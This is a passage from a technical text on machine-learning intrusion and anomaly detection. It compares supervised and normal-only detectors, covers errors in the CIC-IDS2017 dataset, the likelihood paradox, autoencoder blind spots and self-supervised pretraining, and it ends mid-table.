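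Unlike the training data for Zaro's normal-only detectors, the data for the label-free detectors could contain unlabelled attacks. The best label-free detector used boosting to combine several copies of FastABOD, which is based on angles. FastABOD gives a point a high score if the angles between its neighbours, as seen from that point, vary little. They vary little for an outlier because the other points all lie in roughly the same direction, whereas a point inside a cluster has others on all sides.

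| Detector | Unseen attacks detected | All attacks detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (supervised) | 38% | 82% | 94.8% |
| Random forest (supervised) | 35% | 74% | 94.5% |
| AutoGluon (supervised neural network) | 36% | 70% | 90.1% |
| FastABOD (label-free) | 64% | 65% | 85.3% |
| Boosted FastABOD (label-free) | 65% | 76% | 90.8% |

Every supervised detector averaged 40% or less on unseen attacks, while every label-free detector averaged at least 50%. The main strength of this comparison is that it covers 11 datasets, so the pattern cannot depend on a single unusual attack such as Heartbleed.

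However, Zoppi and colleagues did not hold the false-positive rate fixed. They chose each detector's settings to maximise the Matthews correlation coefficient, a single score that combines attacks caught and missed with benign flows passed and flagged. Two detectors tuned this way can raise very different numbers of false alarms. Plain FastABOD misclassified 14.7% of the test data and XGBoost 5.2%, and Zoppi and colleagues note that false alarms are the typical weakness of label-free detectors. Some of the 64% may therefore come from a lower threshold. Zaro's test ruled out that possibility, and the label-free detectors no longer had an advantage.

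Zoppi and colleagues also found that boosted FastABOD tended to make fewer errors overall than XGBoost once unseen attacks exceeded about 10% of the test set. Attacks made up 3% to 80% of the data in their 11 datasets, but unseen attacks are unlikely to reach 10% of traffic on a real network. If only 1 flow in 10,000 is an attack, benign flows determine almost the whole error count, so the detector with fewer false alarms has the lower total even if it misses every new attack.

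### When most unseen attacks were easy

Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) reported the most favourable results for supervised detectors in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*. "Zero-shot" here means that the detector has no training examples of the attack it must find. They held out each of the nine attack classes in UNSW-NB15, a dataset released in 2015, and tested a random forest and a neural network.

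On average, the neural network caught 85.5% of the held-out class and the random forest 80.7%, with false-positive rates of about 0.6% or less. Both models caught at least 90% of unseen exploits, denial-of-service attacks and backdoors. The clear exception was fuzzers, which flood a program with random input to make it fail. The network caught 20% of them and the forest 15%. Detection was about 70 percentage points higher when fuzzers were in the training data.

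Sarhan and colleagues repeated the test on the same recorded traffic, summarised this time by 43 features in NetFlow, a common format for flow records. Average detection rose to 92.5% for the neural network and 87.4% for the random forest. The network now caught 76% of unseen fuzzers and the forest 51%. But detection of unseen exploits fell from 90% to 81% for the network, and from 94% to 59% for the forest. The new summary also divided the traffic into flows differently, producing about 95,000 attack flows instead of 321,000, so the features may not account for the whole change.

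To explain which attacks were hard to detect, Sarhan and colleagues calculated the Wasserstein distance between the training and test data for each feature. This is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Averaged over features, the distance was about 0.2 for most held-out classes and 0.5 for fuzzers, which fits the idea that detection fails when an attack is unlike the others. But the distance was also 0.5 for exploits, which both detectors usually caught, and 1.0 for the Generic class. The neural network caught 96% of Generic attacks and the random forest caught 59%.

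One problem is that this distance compares whole datasets, so removing a large class can change it more than removing a small one. It also doesn't measure direction, so an attack beyond the known ones and an attack on the opposite side of normal traffic can be equally far away.

Sarhan and colleagues' neural network may have done so much better than Zaro's because the held-out classes in UNSW-NB15 were less novel than their names suggest. A single commercial traffic generator produced both the benign traffic and the attacks in that dataset, so different attack classes may share traces of the tool. The nine classes may also overlap more than Zaro's six families. These explanations can't be distinguished from the results alone.

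### Errors in the recorded traffic

The tests by Zaro, by Wilkie and colleagues, and by Zoppi and colleagues all use some version of CIC-IDS2017, so its faults affect much of the evidence. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen had to reconstruct or relabel more than 20% of the flows in the original release.

The largest error was in the software that turned packets into flows. A normal internet connection ends when both sides have sent a closing signal, but the software ended the flow at the first one. The few remaining packets became a separate flow with the same label as the original connection. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset. Many were labelled as attacks although they contained none, and a random forest learned to recognise them by details such as header length.

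The labels were also too broad, because the dataset's creators assigned them by address and time. Anything the attacking machine sent to its victim during an attack counted as malicious, even if the connection failed before any data passed. When Engelen and colleagues moved such flows to a category called "attempted", the number of web password-guessing flows fell from 1,507 to 151, and the number of botnet flows from 1,956 to 738. In the original data, the random forest had identified botnet traffic partly by the packets that reset a failed connection. It caught 45% of botnet flows in the original data and 99% in the corrected data, while its overall accuracy was 99% in both.

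Faults like these can make the detection rate in a held-out family test too high or too low. If failed connections carry attack labels in several families, a classifier can learn to recognise them from five families and then flag them in the sixth without having learned anything about attacks. If the held-out family consists largely of failed connections that look benign, the detection rate will be too low. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* also reports duplicated and misordered packets, and attacks that have no attack label. Unlabelled attacks would contaminate the training data of normal-only detectors.

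Zaro used a later correction from *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022), which covers both CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and counted attempted attacks as benign. But correcting the flows cannot repair the attacks. Engelen and colleagues found that Hulk, a denial-of-service (DoS) tool that should hold connections to a server open, had instead sent requests to close them, which made the attack ineffective. Hulk produced about nine in ten of the DoS flows in their corrected version, so a high DoS detection rate on this traffic mostly reflects how well a detector finds one faulty tool.

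Duplicates are another source of error. Zaro removed 384,746 flows, about 18% of the usable data, that exactly matched another flow with the same label. Many were probably port scans, since Engelen and colleagues' version has 159,023 port-scan flows and Zaro had 7,695 left. After a random split, duplicates inflate results on known attacks, just as near-identical flows from one session do. A held-out family test keeps all copies of the missing attack out of the training data, but one repeated flow can still dominate the family's detection rate.

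A random split can also make a held-out family test too easy, because the benign flows and remaining attacks in the training data come from the same periods as the test data. When Zaro split the data by time instead, average detection of held-out families fell from 76.2% to 69.6% for the random forest, from 40.2% to 37.2% for XGBoost and from 25.8% to 18.2% for the 1D-CNN. Detection fell even though the detectors raised more false alarms than intended, which would normally help them catch more attacks.

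## Learning only the distribution of normal data

A detector trained without attacks cannot overfit to them. It has to find the region where normal data are dense and raise an alarm for everything outside. For a false-positive rate of α, the target is the smallest region that contains a share 1 − α of normal data. This region is a density level set:

C = { x : p⁺(x) > ρ },

where p⁺ is the density of normal data and ρ is the level that leaves a share α outside.

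If a single measurement follows N(0,1) and α is 5%, C runs from −1.96 to 1.96. Many other regions, such as everything below 1.64, also contain 95% of the data and would give the same false-positive rate. C is the smallest of these regions, so it leaves the least space in which an anomaly raises no alarm.

### Uniform noise in place of attacks

Searching for the "smallest" C involves an assumption about anomalies. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, make this assumption explicit by turning the search into ordinary classification. They label the real examples normal, draw artificial points from a known reference distribution, and label those points anomalous. If h(x) is the density of normal data relative to the reference, and a share s of the examples is normal, the best classifier calls x normal exactly where h(x) > (1 − s)/s. This is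 the same rule as for known attacks, with the reference distribution replacing the attacks. Setting s = 1/(1 + ρ) makes the threshold ρ, so the classifier's boundary is the edge of the level set. For ρ = 0.5, that means two normal examples for every artificial one. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a classifier's error approaches its minimum exactly when its normal region approaches the level set.

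The usual reference distribution is uniform noise over the whole input space, which common methods such as nearest-neighbour density estimates assume implicitly. A normal-only detector therefore assumes that anomalies are equally likely everywhere, instead of assuming that future attacks resemble past ones.

Operators can also use this equivalence to compare detectors without examples of attacks. They can measure the false-positive rate on normal data kept out of training, and the share of uniform noise that falls inside the normal region. At equal false-positive rates, the detector that accepts less noise is better. Steinwart and colleagues tried this on 16 months of outgoing traffic from one computer, summarised hourly in 12 features such as the number of sessions and the number of distinct destinations. At nearly every density level, their classifier and a mixture of bell curves did much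 better than a one-class support vector machine and a single bell curve.

That comparison measures how tightly a detector encloses normal traffic. Steinwart and colleagues warn that a detector can do this very well and still catch few intrusions, because real intrusions may not be distributed like the reference. The ideal reference would be the distribution of the attacks themselves, which nobody knows.

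Drawing noise is also impractical with many features. If normal flows fill half the range of each of 82 features, a random point lands among them with probability 2⁻⁸², about 1 in 5 × 10²⁴. Almost every artificial point would be too far from normal traffic to help locate the boundary. Most normal-only detectors therefore compute a score directly from the normal data.

### From normal examples to a score

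The simplest score is the distance from a new flow to its nearest neighbour in the training data. Suppose the training set has four benign flows, each described by its duration in seconds and packet count in tens, and a new flow lasts 7 seconds with 70 packets.

| Training flow | Duration | Packets (tens) | Distance to the new flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 8.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 7.8 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 6.4 |
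| D | 4 | 3 | 5.0 |

The distance to D is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the new flow scores 5. To set a threshold, the operator scores ten benign flows kept out of training and gets 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.2. A threshold of 1.4 gives a false-positive rate of 10%, because only one of the ten scores above it. The new flow raises an alarm at this threshold, but an attack flow lasting 2 seconds with 20 packets scores 1.0 and is missed.

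The threshold has to be set on flows held out of training, because every training flow is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. Setting it also takes far more than ten flows. With 1,000 held-out flows, a threshold meant to give 1% false positives could easily give between 0.4% and 1.6%. With the 20,000 that Zaro used, the range narrows to roughly 0.9% to 1.1%.

An isolation forest uses random cuts instead of distances. It takes a small sample of the training flows, typically 256, picks a feature at random, and cuts the sample at a random value of that feature. It repeats this on each part until the flows are separated or the tree reaches a depth limit. The forest consists of perhaps 100 such trees. A flow in a sparse region is separated from the rest after few cuts. If h is the average number of cuts for a new flow, its score is 2^(−h/c), where c is the number expected for a sample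 of that size, about 10.2 for 256 flows. A flow that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76.

A one-class support vector machine adds up a new flow's similarities to the training flows and subtracts the total from a constant:

score(x) = b − Σ aᵢ · exp( −γ‖x − xᵢ‖² ).

Training chooses the weights aᵢ and the offset b to separate normal data as widely as possible from a point with no similarity to anything. Most weights end up at zero. The setting ν caps the share of training flows left outside the boundary. Ruff and colleagues note that, with this measure of similarity, the method is equivalent to SVDD and finds the density level set when given enough data.

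Deep SVDD replaces the fixed similarity measure with a neural network φ. It scores an input x by ‖φ(x) − c‖², the squared distance from the network's output to a centre c, and training minimises the average score over normal data. A network that maps every input to c would achieve the minimum, but it would also give every attack a score of zero. Designers prevent this collapse by, for example, restricting the network's architecture or adding another training task.

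An autoencoder scores an input x by its reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the network's reconstruction of x. Training reduces this error on normal data, and the hope is that anomalies, which follow different patterns, will reconstruct badly. The autoencoder has to compress its input, because otherwise it could copy any input and reconstruct anomalies as well as normal data.

All five scores can work only if the training sample is clean, covers rare but harmless behaviour and stays up to date. Anomalies must also fall where normal data are sparse.

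### Attacks hidden in the training data

A detector is more likely to learn an undetected attack in its training data as normal if the attack is repetitive. Suppose normal traffic follows N(0,1), and a detector raises an alarm wherever the density is below 0.0145, which gives 1% false positives. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 training flows comes from an attack centred on x = 6. If the attack varies as much as normal traffic, it adds only 0.00004 to the density there, and the detector still flags it. But if its standard deviation is below about 0.003, as it might be for a script that sends nearly identical flows, the density at its centre rises above 0.0145 and the attack passes as normal. If 1% of training flows come from the attack, a standard deviation below 0.28 is enough.

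This arithmetic fits Han and colleagues' finding that repeated anomalies weaken label-free detectors. Autoencoders seem vulnerable too. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites several studies in which autoencoders easily learned to reconstruct anomalies in their training data.

Several adjustments make a detector more tolerant of attacks in its training data. If it measures the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest, an attack needs about ten near-copies in the training data before it looks normal. A larger ν lets a one-class support vector machine leave more of the suspicious training flows outside its boundary. Ruff and colleagues note that shrinking the normal region in this way often causes more false alarms. The right adjustment also depends on how many attacks the data contain, which can differ greatly between datasets,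 according to Pang and colleagues. Removing duplicate flows before training is an easy precaution against the scripted attack, though it doesn't help if each copy differs slightly.

### Harmless behaviour that is rare

A clean sample can still omit some normal behaviour. Zaro trained on 80,000 benign flows. A harmless activity that accounts for 1 flow in 100,000 has a 45% chance of being absent from a sample of that size. On a network with a million flows a day, that activity produces ten flows daily. If the network has 100 such activities, about 45 will be missing from the sample, and they could cause 450 false alarms a day. This hardly matters to an operator who already accepts 10,000 false alarms, but it is far too many for one who wants half of all alarms to be real, which allows only about 76 false alarms.

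A larger sample would cover more of these activities but would not eliminate the false alarms, because a level set excludes the sparsest normal data by design. At a 1% false-positive rate, the false alarms fall repeatedly on the same unusual users and machines, rather than on a random 1% of benign flows. Pang and colleagues warn that in fraud detection this can lead to bias against minority groups whose ordinary behaviour is rare in the data.

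One response is to add a flow to the normal data once an analyst has confirmed that its alarm came from, say, a monthly backup. Ruff and colleagues describe detectors that accept such updates without complete retraining. They also consider one-class methods less sensitive than density models to a sample that over-represents some kinds of normal behaviour. A one-class boundary only has to include a group of normal flows, whereas a density model also has to estimate how common the group is.

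### Normal behaviour that changes

Even a complete sample describes only the period in which it was recorded. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when a measurement is more than 2.58 from zero, and normal traffic then shifts from N(0,1) to N(1,1), perhaps because of a software update. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5.8%, or from 10,000 to 58,000 false alarms per million flows. Zaro's false-positive rates rose much less, but over less than a week.

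The operator can set a new threshold from recent benign flows. In this example it would be 3.33, which brings false positives back to 1% but lowers the detection rate for attacks that follow N(4,1) from 92% to 75%. Retraining also updates the detector's model of normal traffic, but it needs recent data that analysts have had little time to check. The more often an operator retrains, the more likely the detector is to learn an ongoing attack as normal. No retraining schedule avoids both an outdated model and contaminated training data, so the best one depends on how fast the network changes and how quickly its analysts usually find intruders.

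### Density depends on the choice of features

The assumption that anomalies fall where normal data are sparse is harder to defend, because "sparse" depends on how the operator measures the data.

Suppose the natural logarithm of a connection's duration follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so half of all connections last longer than a second. On the logarithmic scale, a connection of 0.018 seconds is two standard deviations below the mean, and a detector with a 5% false-positive rate flags it. In seconds, the density of the same data peaks at 0.018, so the same connection counts as the most normal one possible, even though both scales contain the same information.

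The reason is that stretching a scale spreads the data out and compressing it packs them together. For an invertible change of features f,

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) uses this formula to prove that an invertible change of features can produce practically any ranking of the data by density. One such change makes the density uniform, so that no point is less normal than another. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, a suitable change can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly.

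In their example with coloured pixels, nearly all the pixels are shades of black, and a few are white. The white pixels are about a thousand times rarer, but their colour values fill a volume a thousand times smaller, so their density is the same. A perfect density model flags a particular dark grey, which a person would hardly notice, rather than the white pixels.

Distances depend on units in the same way. A flow lasting 9 seconds with 30 packets is 5 units from training flow D in the earlier table. If the operator records duration in minutes instead, the distance falls to 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 produced by a difference of one packet.

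The theorem shows that a better density model cannot compensate for unsuitable features. It does not show that density fails on typical data, because, as Le Lan and Dinh accept, people rarely choose features to defeat a detector. A ratio of two densities does not depend on scale, because a change of features divides both by the same |f′(x)|. But the second density has to describe anomalies, so the operator again has to guess explicitly what they look like.

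### Why likelihood can favour foreign data

High density can also mislead when the features are fixed and the density is exactly right. Suppose normal flows have 82 independent features, each following N(0,1), and an attack tool imitates them with the same averages but half the standard deviation. A normal flow's squared distance from the centre averages 82, while a fake flow's averages 20.5. The average fake flow therefore has a density about 20 trillion times higher than the average normal flow. An ideal density detector gives nearly every fake flow a lower anomaly score than nearly every normal one, even though hardly any normal flow is close to average in all 82 features at once.

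Deep networks that estimate density do something similar with images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one such network, Glow, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They then measured the density it assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They used bits per dimension, which is lower for images to which the model assigns higher density.

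| Glow's training data | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of about one bit per value means that Glow, when trained on CIFAR-10, gave images of house numbers densities roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than those of CIFAR-10 photographs. When Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give the CIFAR-10 photographs higher densities.

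Glow is an invertible network that turns an image into random-looking noise. It uses the same change-of-features formula to compute the image's density from the density of the noise and how much the network stretches space around the image. The stretching term seemed to explain why house numbers received higher density, but the effect remained when Nalisnick and colleagues made the stretching constant. The effect also appeared in two other types of model.

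Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises three explanations. Regions of high density may lie away from the region that contains almost all the data, as with the fake flows. The models may estimate the density badly. Or the density may depend mostly on low-level features that many image collections share, rather than on what the images depict. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that a model can give house numbers a very high density in a volume so small that their total probability is negligible. This would explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate house numbers, and why the problem arises only when the foreign data are simpler than the normal data.

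Recent experiments support a link between density and simplicity. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by the density that different networks gave them, and again by how small JPEG compression could make them. For four of the networks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.58 to 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They then retrained two networks on a single, very complex photograph. The new density rankings still had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with those of the fully trained networks. A model trained on one complicated picture thus still gave simple images higher density, so its density cannot mainly reflect resemblance to its training data. DINOv2, a network trained to produce representations, was an exception, with rankings almost unrelated to those of most other networks. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution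 of CIFAR-10 images.

A closer fit to normal data does not necessarily improve detection. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal data follow N(0,1) and foreign data follow N(2,1). The correct model, centred on 0, has an AUROC of 0.86. Moving its centre to −1 makes it fit normal data less well but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the shift gives higher anomaly scores to points on the right, where most foreign data lie. Similarly, *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds that partly trained networks mostly detect foreign images better than fully trained ones.

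For the 82 features, an easy remedy is to flag flows with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. Le Lan and Dinh show that this test also depends on the choice of features. Another approach is to correct the density for how simple each image is. Lu and colleagues tried a correction based on JPEG file size, but the corrected ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with the JPEG ranking. They suspect that many successful remedies work by partly cancelling the bias toward simple images, without measuring anything closer to meaning.

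Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each image before measuring its density, more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of normal images. This restores the expected order, in which foreign images are less likely than normal ones, even when the density model receives only noise instead of the image. Most of the detection therefore seems to come from the comparison with stored images, which is close to a nearest-neighbour method.

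### Why autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies

An autoencoder's score measures how well an input fits the patterns in normal data, so an input far from every normal example can still get a low score. Suppose every normal flow lasts between 1 and 10 seconds and sends five packets a second. An autoencoder can compress each flow to its duration and recover the packet count by multiplying by five. A flow lasting 1,000 seconds with 5,000 packets is far outside the training data, but it follows the same rule, so the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly and its anomaly score is zero.

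Bouman and Heskes prove that this happens for principal component analysis and for any autoencoder with only linear operations. Such a model perfectly reconstructs every point on a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface. That surface extends to infinity, so some of these points are arbitrarily far from the normal data.

Many modern autoencoders behave similarly far from their training data. They are often built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Beyond the edge of the data, the units stop switching on or off, so the network becomes linear there. In two-dimensional tests, Bouman and Heskes found areas of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the normal data. Networks with smoother sigmoid units did better at the edges, but they reconstructed some points in the gap between two clusters better than many normal points.

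They also trained an autoencoder on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, compressing each image to two numbers. They searched through pairs of numbers and found one that decoded to a shape unlike any of the three digits. The shape's reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. With the digits 0 and 1, a mixture of the two had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on any normal image was 1.61. Two numbers are far too few for an autoencoder to copy its input, so these failures can't be due to the excess capacity that some researchers had blamed.

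Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately, so their results show that blind spots exist but don't measure how often real anomalies fall into them. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and on the network's random starting state. Sometimes a blind spot vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. An operator without labelled anomalies therefore cannot tell from good performance on normal data whether the autoencoder has blind spots.

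They recommend at least repeating their search by generating inputs from the compressed space and looking for any that are far from normal data but reconstruct well. A penalty for unusual compressed values would be enough to detect the 1,000-second flow, because its duration is extreme. The mixture of 0 and 1 is harder to detect because it lies between the two digits in the compressed space, close to normal images. Other researchers have added a memory of normal examples, which can limit the problem but also makes the autoencoder much worse at reconstructing normal data.

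### The same scores with different representations

Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't have this blind spot, because a point far from every training example always scores high. But the score depends on how distance is measured, and in raw pixels two pictures of the same animal can be further apart than pictures of different animals. The representation therefore largely determines which inputs a normal-only detector flags as anomalous.

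Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and house numbers with a diffusion model, a newer and more flexible density estimator, in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. When they trained the model on pixels, it still gave house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Likelihood became much more useful when they trained the model on representations from an image classifier.

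They then took ImageNet-1K as normal data and tested four other image collections against it. They computed three scores from the representations of three pretrained networks: nearest-neighbour distance, a residual score similar to the reconstruction error of principal component analysis, and likelihood under a diffusion model. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four collections.

| Network that supplied the representation | Nearest-neighbour distance | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
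|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |

Changing the score moved the average by at most 0.03, while changing the representation moved it by up to 0.29. DINOv2 was trained on far more images, but MAE and DINO have the same architecture and both learned from ImageNet-1K without labels. The gap of at least 0.2 between these two comes from their different pretraining tasks.

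## How self-supervised pretraining learns features of normal data

MAE and DINO learned from different proxy tasks, usually called pretext tasks. In most pretext tasks, the network learns to identify how a program altered an example, fill in a part the program hid, or match altered copies of the same example.

### Three families of pretext task

In a typical transformation-prediction task, a program rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network must predict the angle. Telling an upright horse from an upside-down one requires a feature that locates the legs or the head, which may also help tell horses from other things.

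In a masking task, a model predicts a hidden part of an example from the rest. A masked autoencoder (MAE) reconstructs hidden patches of a photograph. With network traffic flows, a model can predict a missing packet count well only if it has learned how packets, bytes and duration normally vary together.

Contrastive learning makes two altered copies, or views, of each example and trains a network to give views of the same example similar representations and views of different examples dissimilar ones. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a well-known version that creates views with random crops, colour changes and blurring. DINO, a related method, also trains a network to give matching outputs for views of the same image, but it doesn't explicitly push the outputs for different images apart.

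### The contrastive loss for two photographs

SimCLR turns a batch of N examples into 2N views. Let z_i be the network's output for view i, and let sim be the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 in opposite directions. If view j comes from the same example as view i, the loss for the pair is

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp( sim(z_i, z_j)/T ) / Σ exp( sim(z_i, z_k)/T ) ],

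where the sum runs over every view k except i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right partner from the other 2N − 1 views.

A batch might contain two photographs, one of a cat and one of a truck, each with views A and B. The network might output cat A = (1, 0), cat B = (0.8, 0.6), truck A = (0, 1) and truck B = (−0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so their dot products are their cosine similarities.

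| | Cat A | Cat B | Truck A | Truck B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | – | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Cat B | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0 |
| Truck A | 0 | 0.6 | – | 0.8 |
| Truck B | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | – |

With T = 0.5, the loss for cat A is

−log [ e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^0 + e^−1.2) ] = −log(4.95 / 6.25) = 0.23.

For cat B the loss is −log(4.95 / 9.27) = 0.63, which is higher because its output is also fairly similar to truck A's. The trucks give the same two values, so the batch average is 0.43. A network that gave all four views the same output would have a loss of log 3 = 1.10.

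Training lowers the average loss mainly by moving cat B and truck A apart. A lower temperature concentrates the loss on pairs like this, where a wrong candidate is similar to the view. At T = 0.1, cat B's loss is 0.13 and cat A's is only 0.0003. Chen and colleagues usually trained on batches of 4,096 photographs, which give each view 8,190 wrong candidates.

### A low loss does not guarantee useful features

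A network can solve a pretext task by a shortcut. Chen and colleagues found that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour alone without learning anything about the objects. Distorting the colours of each crop blocks this shortcut. When they made the distortion eight times stronger, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the representations rose from 59.6% to 63.2%.

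In their experiments, networks that used plain dot products picked the right partner more often than networks that used cosine similarity (92% against 88% for the best cosine version), but their representations gave lower classification accuracy (57% against 64%).

A more basic reason the loss cannot guarantee good features is that it depends only on which views belong together. In the example above, if the cat's views and the truck's views exchanged vectors, the loss would still be 0.43. With thousands of photographs, such shuffling could mix cats and trucks at random without changing the loss. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) proves that a network can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss with representations that are useless for a later task, provided views of different examples never coincide. Since contrastive representations are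 often useful in practice, something besides the loss must group the cats together. A plausible candidate is the network's design, which tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs.

### From a pretrained network to an alarm

Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, describe a simple way to turn these features into a detector. With the threshold included, it has four steps:

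1. Pretrain a network on a pretext task, using a large unlabelled collection or the target's own normal data.
2. Freeze the network, or adapt it with more self-supervised training on the target's normal data.
3. Compute the representations of the normal training examples and fit a normal-only score to them, such as the distance to the nearest neighbours.
4. Score normal examples kept out of steps 1 to 3, and set the threshold for the chosen false-positive rate.

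The examples in step 4 must not have been used to adapt the network or fit the score. An adapted network fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so a threshold set on training examples would be too low and cause extra false alarms.

Reiss and colleagues compared the options in steps 1 and 2 on CIFAR-10. They treated one of its ten classes as normal and the other nine as anomalies, repeated this for every class, and averaged the AUROCs.

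| Source of the features | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Target's normal images only | RotNet (predicts rotations) | 0.901 |
| Target's normal images only | CSI (contrastive) | 0.943 |
| Large collection, then frozen | ResNet (uses ImageNet's labels) | 0.925 |
| Large collection, then frozen | DINO (no labels) | 0.971 |
| Large collection, then adapted | PANDA (starts from a ResNet) | 0.962 |
| Large collection, then adapted | DINO | 0.984 |

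Pretraining DINO on ImageNet gave better features than either method that used only the target's normal images. Adapting the network then roughly halved the gap to a perfect score for both DINO and the ResNet.

Adaptation can also ruin a network. Training it further to bring normal representations closer together can lead it to give every input the same output, because that is the easiest solution. Deep SVDD is at risk of the same collapse. *ADPretrain* (Yao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that naive adaptation often damages features in this way. PANDA limits the damage by stopping early and by penalising changes to parameters that mattered for the original task. Freezing the network avoids the problem, but its features may suit the new data less well.

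### Using the pretext task's error as the score

Early methods skipped step 3. They trained a network on a pretext task using only normal data, then treated poor performance on that task as a sign of an anomaly.

In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) trained a network to identify which of 72 combinations of flips, shifts and rotations had been applied to a normal image. To score a new image, their detector applies all 72 and checks how well the network identifies each one. In the simplest version, the score is based on the average probability the network gives to the correct answer. If that average is 0.9 for a typical normal image and 0.4 for a new one, the new image is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, the full method averaged an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.648 for Deep SVDD, the best of the other methods tested. On larger photographs of cats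 and dogs, it reached 0.888, while none of the others averaged above 0.53.

The method works only if the task is learnable for normal images and harder for anomalies. Golan and El-Yaniv showed this by training a network to tell handwritten digits from their mirror images. When the normal data were all 8s, the network had little to learn because a mirrored 8 still looks like an 8, and the AUROC for detecting 3s was only 0.646. With 3 as the normal digit and 8 as the anomaly, it was 0.957. When they kept 8 as normal and 3 as the anomaly but replaced the mirror image with a sideways shift, the AUROC was 0.919.

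Varied normal data also lowered performance. When the normal class was a broad group of invertebrates, the AUROC fell to 0.580, below that of a one-class support vector machine on raw pixels.

Pretext error and distance between representations can give conflicting results. An anomaly with an obvious top and bottom may be easy to orient, and so have a low error on a rotation task, even though its representation is far from every normal one. Reiss and colleagues tried both scores with MAE and reported only nearest-neighbour results because reconstruction error worked badly. Pretext error is still used where it suits the task. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use it in *Fascinating Supervisory Signals and Where to Find Them* to detect anomalies in tables, where rotating or cropping an example makes no sense. They argue that because most training examples are normal, the network mainly learns regularities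 shared by normal data, so anomalies produce larger errors.

### Why fine-tuning on attack labels is different

An operator with labelled attacks could replace steps 3 and 4 with a classifier and fine-tune the whole network on the labels. Pretraining helps when labels are scarce. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 images per class. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 75.5% of new images, compared with 48.4% for a network of the same design trained only on those labels.

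That test contains new examples of known classes. After fine-tuning on attack labels, a pretrained classifier can still make the likelihood-ratio mistake of classifying an unfamiliar attack as benign. Freezing the network keeps its features unchanged, but training a classifier on them still selects features by how well they separate the known attacks.

### Does pretraining help with new kinds of anomaly?

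Supporters of self-supervised pretraining argue that it can learn features a classifier discards, such as duration when it does not help to separate known attacks from benign traffic. A masking task that hides the duration makes the network predict it from other features, so the network has to learn which durations are usual for which connections. A nine-hour connection could then stand out, even though no recorded attack lasted that long. They add that unlabelled data are far more plentiful than labelled attacks, and that a pretext task can be solved only by learning structure that normal examples share.

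Self-supervised pretraining learns features without labelled anomalies, but someone has to choose the pretext task, and that choice, like a set of labels, makes some anomalies easier to detect than others.

The gap between DINO and CSI suggests that more data helps, although the two methods also differ in other ways. The CIFAR-10 test may also overstate the benefit of pretraining. ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs, trucks and aeroplanes, so when cats are the normal class, the "anomalies" are kinds of object that the network has already learned to represent. An operator looking for a new kind of attack cannot assume that the pretraining data included anything like it.

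MAE shows that the amount of data is not enough by itself. Reiss and colleagues computed nearest-neighbour distances from both networks' representations and got these average AUROCs:

| Pretrained network | CIFAR-10 | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
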